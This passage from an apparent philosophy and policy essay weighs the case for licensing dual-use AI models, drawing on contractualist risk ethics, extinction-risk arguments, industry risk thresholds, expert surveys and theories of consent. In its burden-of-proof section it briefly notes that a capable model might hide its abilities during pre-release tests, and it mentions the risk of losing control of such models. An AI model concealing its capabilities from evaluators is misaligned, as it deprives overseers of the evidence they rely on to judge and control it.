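Barbara Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, argues that theories of rights have no distinctive answer to how much risk is too much. Risking harm and causing harm are the same conduct, seen before and after the result. A driver therefore can't work out how fast she may go from whether she hits someone, which she learns only afterwards. In Fried's view, the theories that do set a limit end up comparing total costs with total benefits. Fried also separates the question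 of which risks the state should allow from the question of who should pay for the damage. Licensing addresses the first, so a developer's promise to compensate victims does not show that the state should allow the release.

### Judging by chances or by outcomes

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, which is meant to avoid adding up harms and benefits. Under this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principle that allows it. People may complain only on their own behalf, and their complaints cannot be added together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a choice between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. Contractualism requires saving Ann, because her complaint if she were not saved would be stronger than that of any one person with a headache.

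Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's complaint against a risk. The ex ante view measures it by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while the ex post view measures it by what she ends up suffering.

Rüger adapts an example from the philosopher Johann Frick, who defends the ex ante view. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with one paralysed leg. Another would let 999,000 recover completely but would certainly fail for the other 1,000, who have an unusual gene and would die. The doctors once knew who those children were but have lost the records.

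Suppose a life in full health is worth 10 points, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine gives each child 8 points. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of 10 points, which is worth 9.99. On the ex ante view, the doctors should choose the second, because it is better for every child as far as anyone can tell. Frick points out that someone choosing for a single child would make the same choice. On the ex post view, the doctors should choose the first, because under the second 1,000 children die and each loses the 8 points the first would have given them, whereas a child with a paralysed leg loses only 2.

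Both views have awkward consequences. If the doctors find the lost records, the ex ante view rules out the vaccine it supported a minute earlier, because 1,000 children now have a strong complaint. Rüger thinks that learning the children's names should not matter so much. In another of his examples, a villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must let him either kill the hostage in the weakest box or disfigure the other 25, which would reduce each of their lives from 10 points to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weakest box, you should save her on both views. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's prospects are worth about 9.62 points if you let the villain kill and 9.52 if you save the person in the weakest box, so on the ex ante view you should let that person die.

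*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* also objects that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims should be compensated for the harm they suffer and not merely for the risk they ran. The ex post view avoids these problems but seems to forbid aviation and bridge building, since both are certain to kill someone eventually. Holm argues that the ex post view is still viable. In a companion article, *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012), Fried concludes that many contractualist principles amount to adding up costs and benefits under another name, and that the rest "would rule out all action" if people applied them to ordinary risks.

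Now suppose a country of a million people is deciding whether to release an AI model. The model will cure a disease that would otherwise leave everyone with a paralysed leg, but attackers will use it to kill 1,000 people, and nobody can tell in advance whom. The figures match those for the vaccines, and the two views reach the same verdicts as before. The ex ante view favours releasing the model, and the ex post view favours withholding it.

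A one in 1,000 chance of death is an expected loss of 0.01 points per person, or a thousandth of a healthy life. For someone with 40 healthy years left, that is about two weeks. Few models would benefit everyone that much, and if a model is worth less than that to each person, even the ex ante view opposes releasing it. The benefits may also be uneven. A farmer who never uses the model still bears the risk, so her complaint against releasing it is stronger than a user's complaint against withholding it, unless the user would gain the equivalent of at least two weeks of healthy life.

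A licence that prevented 900 of the 1,000 deaths would be worth 0.009 points to each person beforehand. But the authority might wrongly refuse the security researcher who works alone. Suppose she would lose 0.1 points if refused, and the authority refuses 5% of harmless applicants. If the refusals are unpredictable, her expected loss is 0.005 points, which is less than the licence is worth to each member of the public. But if the rules exclude anyone without an employer, she knows from the start that she will lose 0.1 points, about eleven times what the licence is worth to anybody else. The ex ante view therefore supports a licence with occasional, unpredictable mistakes but not one that predictably excludes her. The ex post view supports both, since each of the 900 people who would otherwise die loses far more than she does.

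### When everyone would die

A risk of human extinction differs from the risk in the vaccine example because extinction would leave nobody to pay compensation, receive it or learn from the mistake. The 999,000 survivors in the vaccine example could look after the victims' families and stop using the vaccine.

Extinction also removes the difference between one person's risk and the group's. If eight billion people each face a separate one in a million chance of death, about 8,000 of them will die. If they all share a single one in a million chance of extinction, probably nobody will die, but otherwise everyone will. Each person's risk is the same in both cases, and so is the expected number of deaths, 8,000. Contractualists consider individual complaints one at a time, so they have trouble explaining why the shared risk might be worse. Someone who thinks it is worse has to appeal to something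 else, such as the loss of all future generations.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. GPT-5 could do far more good than saving five minutes, but eight billion lives might be at stake instead of four, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the danger. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger duty of restraint than the driver.

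Häggström accepts that some risks are small enough to ignore. A one in 10^30 chance of extinction would not matter, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. A one in a million chance is harder to dismiss, because it means 8,000 expected deaths, "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But Häggström does not treat this calculation as decisive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss resembles Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance of infinite reward is supposed to outweigh everything else. If future generations are included, and 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future, the same one in a million chance means ten billion expected deaths. Häggström now considers the argument about future generations an impractical detour, since the danger to people alive today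 is reason enough to act.

These doubts are much weaker when the probability is high. The passengers should refuse a 1% chance of dying, and the case for refusing doesn't depend on a Pascalian argument. Häggström puts the current risk from AI in double-digit percentages, where the doubts would hardly apply, but that estimate is disputed.

In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of an existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 2%. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for the extinction risk someone would accept to let AI development continue. Readers mistook Aaronson's 2% for a forecast, so in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023) he separately estimated the chance that the race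 to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which he also put at about 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

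The releases might not be independent, though. The 2% could represent doubt about whether one widely used safety method works at all. Every release would then be safe if the method works, so the total risk would stay near 2%. But later models are more capable, so each might carry more risk. Either way, a developer who calls one release acceptable has to count the risk from later releases, including its competitors'.

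### Limits in other industries and proposals for AI

Regulators of some dangerous industries set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes examples from aviation and nuclear power and considers whether AI could have similar limits.

| Setting | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | At most one in a billion per flight-hour | Failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing |
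| UK nuclear power, upper limit | One in 10,000 a year for each plant | Risk of death to a member of the public, unacceptable above this level |
| UK nuclear power, lower limit | One in a million a year for each plant | The same risk, broadly acceptable below this level |
| Aaronson's Faust parameter | Perhaps one in 50 in total | Existential catastrophe, in return for answers to humanity's greatest questions |

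Between the two nuclear limits, an operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) by adding safety measures until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP for frontier AI because the usual method of combining probability with severity breaks down if the severity of extinction seems infinite. But ALARP has a similar problem, because if the harm is infinite, no safety measure is grossly disproportionate and the developer would never be allowed to release anything.

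The nuclear limits in the table apply to one person's risk, so they are a poor guide to extinction. If AI had a one in a million chance each year of killing everyone, the risk to each person would count as broadly acceptable, even though the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths a year. Some regulators therefore also limit how often accidents of different sizes may happen. Suppose a rule allows an accident with ten deaths once in 1,000 years and tightens the limit in proportion to the number of deaths. An accident that killed 10,000 people could then happen only once in a million years. One that killed eight billion could happen only once in 800 billion years, and no developer could prove that a model was that safe.

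At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which the risk from their models would be intolerable. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the thresholds so far are largely qualitative or based on what a model can do. A phrase such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons identifies the right concern but doesn't specify how much uplift is too much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that many companies measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes compared with a baseline, but choose different baselines. Measuring marginal risk can also hide growth in the total. If 20 developers each compare their model with the latest one on the market, each might add only half a percentage point to the risk, but together they would add ten percentage points.

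*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to limit the risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would cap it. In the plan's worked example, three companies developing AI at full speed have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the regime reduces that to about 40%. These figures are illustrative judgments, not measurements, but they show how a rule can greatly reduce the risk and still allow 20 times what Aaronson would accept. A government would have to decide whether to judge such a rule by how much it reduces the risk or by how much risk is left.

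Koessler and colleagues think numerical limits can stop companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after they have seen the results. But a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using the limits to inform, but not determine, decisions about releasing a model.

### What 272 experts estimated

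For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as before, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

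Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 were at least 5%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures into an overall chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap and their causes are linked.

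A catastrophe in this study can be much less severe than extinction. The definition includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or similarly large damage to something like democracy. A cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify, so the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks is not comparable to Aaronson's 2%.

The experts may also have overestimated the risks. They study AI risk but have no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some volunteered, and people who were already worried may have been more likely to do so. The experts also rated only their own areas, where they may worry most. The number of raters for each risk ranged from 34 to 163, and about 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. In earlier forecasting tournaments,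 estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, but at least one tournament counted only disasters that killed more than 800 million people, so the gap between those estimates and the panel's is partly due to the definition.

The published figures are averages, which can hide sharp disagreement. If four of five experts thought the chance was 5% and the fifth thought it was 85%, the average would be 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe.

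They also say that many official frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That depends on whether the framework limits the risk to each person or to society. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year. If the catastrophe killed a million of the world's eight billion people, the average person's yearly risk of dying in it would be about one in 170,000. That lies between Britain's two nuclear limits, so a plant posing that risk could stay open, but its operator would have to reduce the risk as far as practicable. A limit on large accidents would be much harder to meet. The study therefore gives governments good reason to demand precautions, but it does not show that any particular release imposes too much risk.

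### Who has to prove what

A critic of licensing could say that all these numbers are guesses, so nobody can show that a model exceeds any limit. Häggström agrees that there are no reliable probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI, and gives three reasons why testing a model before its release does not supply them. Testers cannot try every situation the model will be used in. A capable model might hide its abilities during the tests. And the company has to run the model to test it, so any danger to the testers begins before the results are known. A record of safe releases is also weak evidence that the next one will be safe. If each release carried a 2% chance of extinction, there would still be about an 82% chance of getting through ten releases without one.

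Häggström replies that the developer should have to show convincingly that the risk is small, because the developer is the one who wants to create it. Makers of medicines already carry a similar burden. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely but had not settled the matter when the test went ahead. In their report, dated 1946, they still called further work on the subject "highly desirable". It is now known that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge did not know that when they took the risk.

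A strict burden of proof could stop almost any new technology, since nobody can prove that something untried is safe. Aaronson asks who gave earlier inventors the right to release the printing press, electricity or cars. Aaronson also thinks that opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s drove up its cost, which made the world depend more on fossil fuels and contributed to climate change. Refusing permission can also lead to deaths, and regulators will tend to overlook them if only the developer has to produce evidence.

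One way to limit the burden is to apply it only when the authority can describe a credible route to a disaster, as the physicists could in 1945, and when small failures would not give enough warning. With most tools for finding software flaws, a developer can start with a few hundred users, see whether break-ins increase, and withdraw access if they do. It is therefore reasonable to ask the state for evidence of unusual danger before it restricts these tools. But if laboratory studies showed that a model gave novices substantial help with designing pathogens, the developer should have to show that its safeguards prevent such help before releasing the model.

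The risk of losing control of a very capable model is harder to address, because nobody yet knows what evidence would rule it out. Requiring proof that it won't happen would in practice ban such models. To avoid a ban, a government would have to say what weaker evidence it would accept, and therefore how large a chance of extinction it would tolerate.

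## Individual consent and collective consent

If a government decided how large a chance of catastrophe to tolerate, it would be accepting that risk for everyone it governs. The fourth premise of the licensing argument concerns only people who have not accepted the risk, so it matters whether a government can accept it for them. A patient accepts the risk of an operation by agreeing to it herself, but a risk from an AI model can fall on millions of people at once, and some would agree to it while others would refuse.

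### What makes consent valid

*Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016) describes what doctors and researchers usually mean by informed consent. The patient must be competent to decide, and nobody may coerce her. The doctor must give her the relevant information, and she must understand it before she authorises the treatment. She also needs a real option to refuse, because careful thought cannot make up for having no alternative.

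Ticking a box to accept a company's terms of service rarely meets these conditions. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on the notices that ask internet users to agree to data collection. Very few people read these notices closely, because they are long and full of legal jargon. Some designs trick people into agreeing, and the constant requests wear them down. Someone who accepts the terms of an AI model probably knows no more about the risk of a cyberattack than she did before. If her employer requires her to use the model, she cannot easily refuse the terms.

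Even a well-informed user can accept a risk only for herself. Suppose a model's terms of use truthfully stated that the model had a 10% chance of helping someone kill a million people, and a million users read this and agreed. In a country of 50 million, the other 49 million people would bear 98% of the risk without having agreed to it.

The user may not have consented even to an attack on herself. Doody's *Chance, consent, and COVID-19* discusses an example from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a mugger robs a tired commuter who takes a short, unsafe route home. She knew about the danger but still has a complaint against the mugger, whereas someone who loses a fair lottery has no complaint. Doody suggests that the difference is reciprocity. Poker players expose each other to the same kind of loss that they risk themselves, but the commuter doesn't expose the mugger to any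 such loss. An AI user who is attacked is in the commuter's position, even if she knew that criminals used the same model.

### Why everyone cannot have a veto

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that the medical rule is unusual because it lets one patient with no expertise overrule many doctors. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that this rule does not work for decisions that affect large groups. Häggström presents the argument as a dilemma. If everybody affected by an engineering project may veto it, nobody can build anything large. If they may not, Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because the arrangement "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

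The veto would block even very popular projects. Suppose each person affected by a new bridge has a 99.99% chance of agreeing to it, independently of the others. If the bridge affects 10,000 people, the chance that they all agree is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. If it affects 100,000, the chance is about one in 22,000. Some people would also refuse just to make the builder pay them to agree.

Hansson has two further objections. The first is that a company usually cannot draw up an exact list of the people its project will affect. The second, which Hansson considers more important, is that asking for consent invites people to accept or reject a finished proposal when they might have wanted to help shape it. People who live near a planned power station might prefer a smaller one, but on a consent form they could only answer yes or no. Hansson thinks informed consent can still work between a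 company and an individual customer or employee, so an AI developer could obtain it from a user but not from the public.

Ordinary life raises the same difficulty. An unlimited right against risk creates the problem of paralysis, and Steigleder cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's 1985 essay on consent to risky activity in connection with it. Letting people waive that right would help very little, because a driver would still need permission from every pedestrian along her route. If consent matters, it must matter mainly for risks that are unusually large or that people have good reason to want a say in.

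### How technology differs from medicine

Giving everyone a veto is unworkable because a technology can affect so many people at once. *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) finds three differences between medicine and technology other than the number of people affected.

Consent to medical treatment differs from consent to a new technology in three ways. First, people mostly agree about the aim of medicine but often dispute the aims of a new technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts argued that the existing network was good enough for messages, and called the new masts "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Second, researchers test medicines under controlled conditions, so a doctor can describe the risks fairly precisely. Risk estimates for other technologies depend more on assumptions about who will use a product and how. Third, a patient who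 goes to a doctor has already accepted the basic ideas of modern medicine, but someone who lives near a phone mast may not have accepted anything about the technology.

Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need a wider debate than medical decisions do, including about whether anyone needs the product, but that each person's judgment should count for less. In several European countries, groups of laypeople learn about a technology and discuss whether its risks are acceptable. They advise the experts, who do not have to follow the advice, whereas a doctor must respect a patient's refusal.

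A dual-use model that helps to design vaccines resembles medicine in serving an aim almost everyone shares, but nobody can describe its risks as precisely as those of a vaccine, because they depend on what a few malicious strangers decide to do. Asveld limits the authority of laypeople partly because trained experts are usually better at estimating risks. That reason is weaker for AI, since the 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed disagreed sharply about the chance of a catastrophe. Asveld also thinks experts have no special authority on whether a risk is worth taking, which is a moral question.

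### Consent that nobody gave

If asking everyone is impossible, perhaps people can consent without being asked. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong considers this possibility for proposals to alter the climate deliberately, such as spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Häggström thinks geoengineering is perhaps the closest analogy in the literature to releasing superhuman AI, because either could affect almost everyone on Earth.

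Wong compares explicit consent, which people actually give, with two substitutes. Implied consent is consent inferred from what people do in similar situations. For example, if they already accept one technology, a planner might infer that they accept another with the same level of risk. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under specified conditions, such as being fully rational and well informed. The philosopher John Rawls used a hypothetical agreement to defend principles of justice. The ex ante view of contractualism is similar, since it depends on what each person could reasonably accept given her chances.

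Hypothetical consent can justify some decisions. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious accident victim because the victim would almost certainly agree if she were awake. But critics, including the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, deny that a hypothetical agreement binds anyone. Even if a woman would have sold her bicycle to a neighbour for $200 last week, the neighbour may not take the bicycle today and leave $200 on her doorstep.

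A defender could reply that hypothetical consent shows that an arrangement is fair, and that people should accept fair arrangements. Wong points out that consent may then be redundant, because fairness is already the reason to accept the arrangement. People with different religions and ideas of a good society may also disagree about which imaginary conditions are fair. The surgeon avoids both problems because she cannot ask her patient and can be fairly sure of the answer. A developer planning to release a powerful model can ask the public, and cannot be sure of the answer because the public is divided. A developer who believes that people would accept the risk once they understood the benefits has a good reason to explain the benefits and ask.

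Wong thinks the kind of consent people demand depends on the kind of democracy they believe in. People who think citizens should take part directly in decisions will want explicit consent, while people who are content to elect representatives may think it enough that people would accept the institutions that decide. Wong describes a proposal of the second kind from the researchers Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who would treat a decision about geoengineering as legitimate if it came from legitimate political institutions that represented everyone affected and respected their moral rights.

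Häggström also gives up on individual consent for AI, but thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" before they proceed. Even if nothing went catastrophically wrong, he argues, their plans would disrupt every part of the labour market and radically change society, so people have a claim to be consulted about what happens if the plans succeed as well as if they fail. He thinks such consent would require elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue and voters were well informed about them, and wrote in August 2025 that neither condition held.

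Elections are a crude way to find out whether the public consents. A voter may prefer one party's policy on AI and another's on taxes, and she votes once every few years while developers release models every few months. A legislature could partly solve this by passing a law about a type of capability instead of voting on each model. Whether a president or minister could decide without such a law is a question of legal authority as well as consent.

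### When a person and the public disagree

Collective consent is a group's acceptance of a risk through a procedure that binds its members, such as a vote or a statute. Both the group and a person exposed to the risk may consent or not, which gives four combinations.

| | The public accepts the risk | The public rejects the risk |
|---|---|---|
| An exposed person accepts it | Households agree to a trial of an AI model on their power line, and the law allows it | A biologist wants a model released that the legislature has refused to allow |
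| An exposed person rejects it | A resident near a planned nuclear plant loses a national vote | A developer publishes a model's weights although the residents and the legislature object |

In the first case, an electricity company wants an AI model to search for flaws in a line that serves 500 households, and the search might cut off the power. All the households agree, and the legislature has passed a law allowing such trials. If nobody else is at risk, the fourth premise gives no reason to require a licence. But the households consented only to the trial the company described. If the company concealed that an earlier trial had cut off the power for a week, neither the households nor the legislature made an informed decision.

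The biologist understands that the model could help someone make a pathogen, and she would gladly run that risk for the sake of better vaccines. But if an attack could hit anyone in a country of ten million, she can consent only to her own share of the danger, which is one ten-millionth. The legislature can refuse on behalf of the others without being paternalistic, because it is not protecting her from her own choice. She may still complain that it has restricted her freedom, and answering that complaint requires the second and third premises.

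The resident near the nuclear plant has the hardest complaint to answer. Suppose the plant would supply power to the whole country, and 60% of voters approve it, but most people in the nearest town vote against it. At Britain's upper limit for nuclear risk, one in 10,000 a year, a resident who stayed for 40 years would have about a one in 250 chance of dying because of the plant. At the lower limit, one in a million a year, the chance would be about one in 25,000. Few people would think the vote was enough to justify the higher risk. The lower risk is similar to many that other people's activities already impose on her, and she gets electricity in return.

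The argument for a licence is strongest when the public and the people exposed both reject a serious risk. Häggström suggests that AI companies are close to this position. In his earlier example, the taxi driver at least asked the passengers before trying to jump the bridge, whereas Sam Altman had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people about GPT-5. But failing to ask people is different from ignoring their refusal. A legislature that has never debated a risk has neither accepted nor rejected it, and some citizens might have agreed to it.

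### A risk that only the willing bear

Suppose that an AI model designs experimental drugs for adults who want to try them on themselves. The users understand the danger, and nobody could use the model to make a weapon. Everyone at risk has accepted the risk, so the fourth premise fails. A state that still required a licence would have to defend the requirement on paternalist grounds, as a restriction on people for their own good. Mill rejected such restrictions on competent adults, and Flanigan would probably reject this one too.

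Cases this simple are rare. Doody considers a similar argument about pandemic lockdowns in the Australian state of Victoria. Critics could say that the state had no right to close bars, because everyone who went to one had accepted the risk of infection. Doody replies that some customers believed false claims about the virus, and that the staff were there because they needed the wages. Customers who fell ill would also take up hospital care that other people needed.

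The first two objections call for honest warnings and protection for workers, neither of which requires a licence. How much the third matters depends on how many people fall ill and when. If 1,000 people took experimental drugs and each had a 1% chance of needing intensive care, about ten would need a bed. A city with 50 such beds could easily absorb ten extra patients over a year, but if they all fell ill in one week, they would fill a fifth of the beds. A state could reduce this risk by limiting how many people start taking the drugs at the same time.

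### May a majority accept a grave risk for a minority?

A majority may be more likely to be right than any of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a common defence of democracy based on the Condorcet jury theorem. If 10,001 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 51% chance of getting it right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 49% chance, for example because a company has misled them, that falls to about 2%.

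The theorem might help with a factual question, such as whether a safeguard works, but not with deciding whether one group may endanger another. Westra (2000), in *The Disvalue of ‘Contingent Valuation’ and the Problem of the ‘Expectation Gap’*, criticises making environmental decisions by asking local people what they prefer, objecting that majorities may support choices that harm minorities even when everyone is informed and free to choose. If nine million people get cheaper services from an AI model and one million others bear nearly all the risk, a 90% vote in favour may mean only that nobody outside the exposed group objects.

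In Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2016), a debate about the duty to obey the law, one contributor objects that a fairly reliable procedure is not enough to bind people. People can choose which sausage maker to trust, but they cannot choose a different legislature in the same way. Someone who knowingly submits to a risky procedure may have to accept the result, but that does not mean others may impose it on her.

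If this objection ruled out every binding vote, it would bring back the veto, and no government could build a road. A more modest conclusion is that a majority must do more for the minority as the risk to it grows. For a small risk, a fair vote and a share of the benefits may be enough. For a larger one, the majority should pay for protection, help people move if the risk is local, and consider whether it could share the burden more evenly. Some risks would be too grave to impose by any vote. Giving the exposed group a veto might only push dangerous projects towards people with less political influence.

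AI risks rarely fall on a single town. A release that leads to more cyberattacks may mainly harm small firms and public hospitals that cannot patch their software quickly. A pandemic would mainly kill people who are old or already ill. To find out whether the people most exposed to a risk accept it, a legislature could ask these groups separately, and explain its decision if it went ahead against their wishes.

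### Who speaks for foreigners and future people?

One country's voters cannot accept a risk on behalf of the rest of the world. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, but someone in any country could use an open-weight model from an American company to attack a hospital in Kenya. Wong discusses the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. For a pathogen that could spread worldwide, the principle would require something like a global vote, which no institution can organise.

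International treaties are the nearest substitute, but they represent people through governments, some of them unelected. Hansson's argument also implies a second problem. If every government can veto a project, hardly any projects will go ahead, but if most governments can outvote the rest, some populations will bear a risk that even their own governments rejected.

Future people cannot consent to a risk, either individually or by voting. The philosopher Ekeli proposes that we can reasonably assume they will have the same basic physical needs as people today, and rely on that instead. On this view, it is wrong to impose a risk on future generations without a strong enough reason if the risk threatens their ability to meet those needs and the assessment is based on scientific scenarios of how the harm would happen. A model that helped somebody release a lasting crop disease could meet both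 conditions. Extinction fits less easily because it would leave no future people with unmet needs, so we would need a different argument to explain why it is wrong.

Licensing can also harm foreigners and future people. A clinic in a poor country may depend on a free open-weight model that an American licensing law would keep off the internet. People born in 2050 may need a medicine that a licensing authority delayed. Neither group has consented to licensing or to release, so their lack of a vote does not by itself favour either.

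### Does silence or mass use count as acceptance?

Many millions of people use AI models, and a developer might infer from this that the public has accepted the risks. Wong raises several doubts about such arguments from implied consent. They assume that the choices people make as customers reveal what they would choose as citizens, and that these preferences stay the same over time. They also require an objective way to compare the risks of different technologies, and they give great power to the experts who decide what people's behaviour implies.

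People can use a product that all of them would vote to ban. Suppose a million people each gain $500 a year from using a model, and each user adds a tenth of a cent to everybody's expected losses from cyberattacks. Using the model costs each person almost nothing and gains her $500, so everyone uses it. Together they add $1,000 to each person's expected losses, which leaves each of them $500 worse off than if nobody used it. Every user could therefore consistently support a ban. If the benefit were $1,500, they would all be better off using the model, but the number of users would be the same.

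Silence is even harder to interpret than use. It can count as agreement at a meeting where the chair asks for objections, because everyone present knows the question and can easily answer it. But someone who has never heard of a model's ability to write exploits has had no chance to object, so her silence doesn't show that she accepts it.

### What the public wants

Surveys can show what people think without relying on what they buy. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. The voters thought the dangers of AI were more likely and more damaging than the experts did.

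Voters and experts answered the question "In your opinion, who should manage risks from advanced AI?" More than half of each group chose an option that combined international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 26% of voters and 15% of experts chose technology companies. Voters were warier of national governments than experts were. Both groups also chose whether "we" should respond to the risks by pausing development, slowing it down, keeping the same pace or speeding it up. Significantly more voters than experts wanted to pause or slow down.

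The samples were small enough that chance alone could shift a figure near 50% by about five percentage points for the voters and nine for the experts. Only 1.5% of the 8,000 experts contacted took part, and those who did may have differed from the rest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also expected opinions to keep changing, so the results are a poor guide to what voters think in late 2026.

The answers to these questions would not have established consent even if they were recent. People answered without being told how large a risk they would be running or what they would gain from it, and their answers did not bind them to anything. The answers also did not clearly favour a licence, since a voter could want slower development and still distrust any national agency that might issue licences.

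An assembly can give people time to learn about a question before they answer it. Organisers choose members at random, usually to match the wider population in gender, education, region and similar traits. The members hear from people with different interests and then write joint recommendations. Kyi and colleagues point to Irish assemblies on abortion and same-sex marriage, and propose "consent assemblies" that would decide whether and on what conditions companies could collect people's data or train AI on it. Because this is only a proposal, it offers no evidence of what an assembly would decide about dangerous capabilities.

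A similar assembly on dual-use AI could set conditions instead of only saying yes or no, which would meet one of Hansson's objections. Its members might accept public access to a tool that finds software flaws, provided that the developer checked users' identities and gave hospitals early warning. But a small assembly can misrepresent the public by chance. If 55% of people would accept a risk after careful discussion, about 13% of randomly chosen assemblies of 100 would have a majority against it. People who did not attend would also not have authorised anything. In Ireland, voters made the final decisions on marriage and abortion in referendums, which is a better model if the aim is consent and not just good advice.

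The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would stay until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably.

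Under this proposal, the prohibition would stay in place unless both scientists and voters actively supported lifting it. But the statement does not define "strong support" or specify which public would have to give it. A 60% majority in an American referendum might satisfy some signatories, while others might want support from most of the world. The statement also covers only superintelligence, so it gives no direct guidance about a model that merely finds flaws in software.

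### The public may also reject a licence

If the public can accept a risk, it can choose to live with that risk rather than require a licence. Suppose a legislature hears evidence that AI tools will lead to more break-ins, consults the hospitals and small firms most likely to suffer, and votes against licensing the tools. Advocates of licensing could then no longer argue that the public had not consented, at least for the people the legislature represents. They could still appeal to the interests of foreigners, or argue that the risk to a minority was too grave for a majority to accept.

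Not every law against regulation counts as acceptance of this kind. Montana's Right to Compute Act makes licensing harder, but its examples leave out cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it is weak evidence that Montanans considered those dangers and accepted them. The absence of a federal licensing law is even weaker evidence, because Congress may fail to pass a law for many reasons.

Licensing also burdens people who have not agreed to it. The security researcher may vote against the scheme, lose, and then be refused a licence. In the earlier example, a test that identified nine of ten malicious users also excluded about 50,000 harmless ones, and some hospitals might suffer attacks that those people could have prevented. If everyone affected by a licensing law could veto it, no legislature could pass one. Supporters of licensing therefore cannot demand unanimous consent for releasing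 a model while accepting a bare majority for restricting it.

The two decisions differ in how easily the public can reverse them. Kyi and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum report, according to which people who consent should be able to withdraw later. A legislature can repeal a licensing law, although it cannot undo the delays the law caused to medicines or repairs. It can also start requiring a license for an online service that turns out to be dangerous. But once a developer has published a model's weights, no later vote can remove the copies. A legislature unsure what the public wants therefore has more reason to wait for clear acceptance before allowing the release of dangerous weights than before allowing a company to offer the same model online.

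## Why ask for permission in advance instead of imposing liability afterwards

The fifth premise of the licensing argument is that requiring permission in advance achieves something that liability afterwards cannot. The argument needs this premise because, even if the public has not accepted a risk, a state could let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm.

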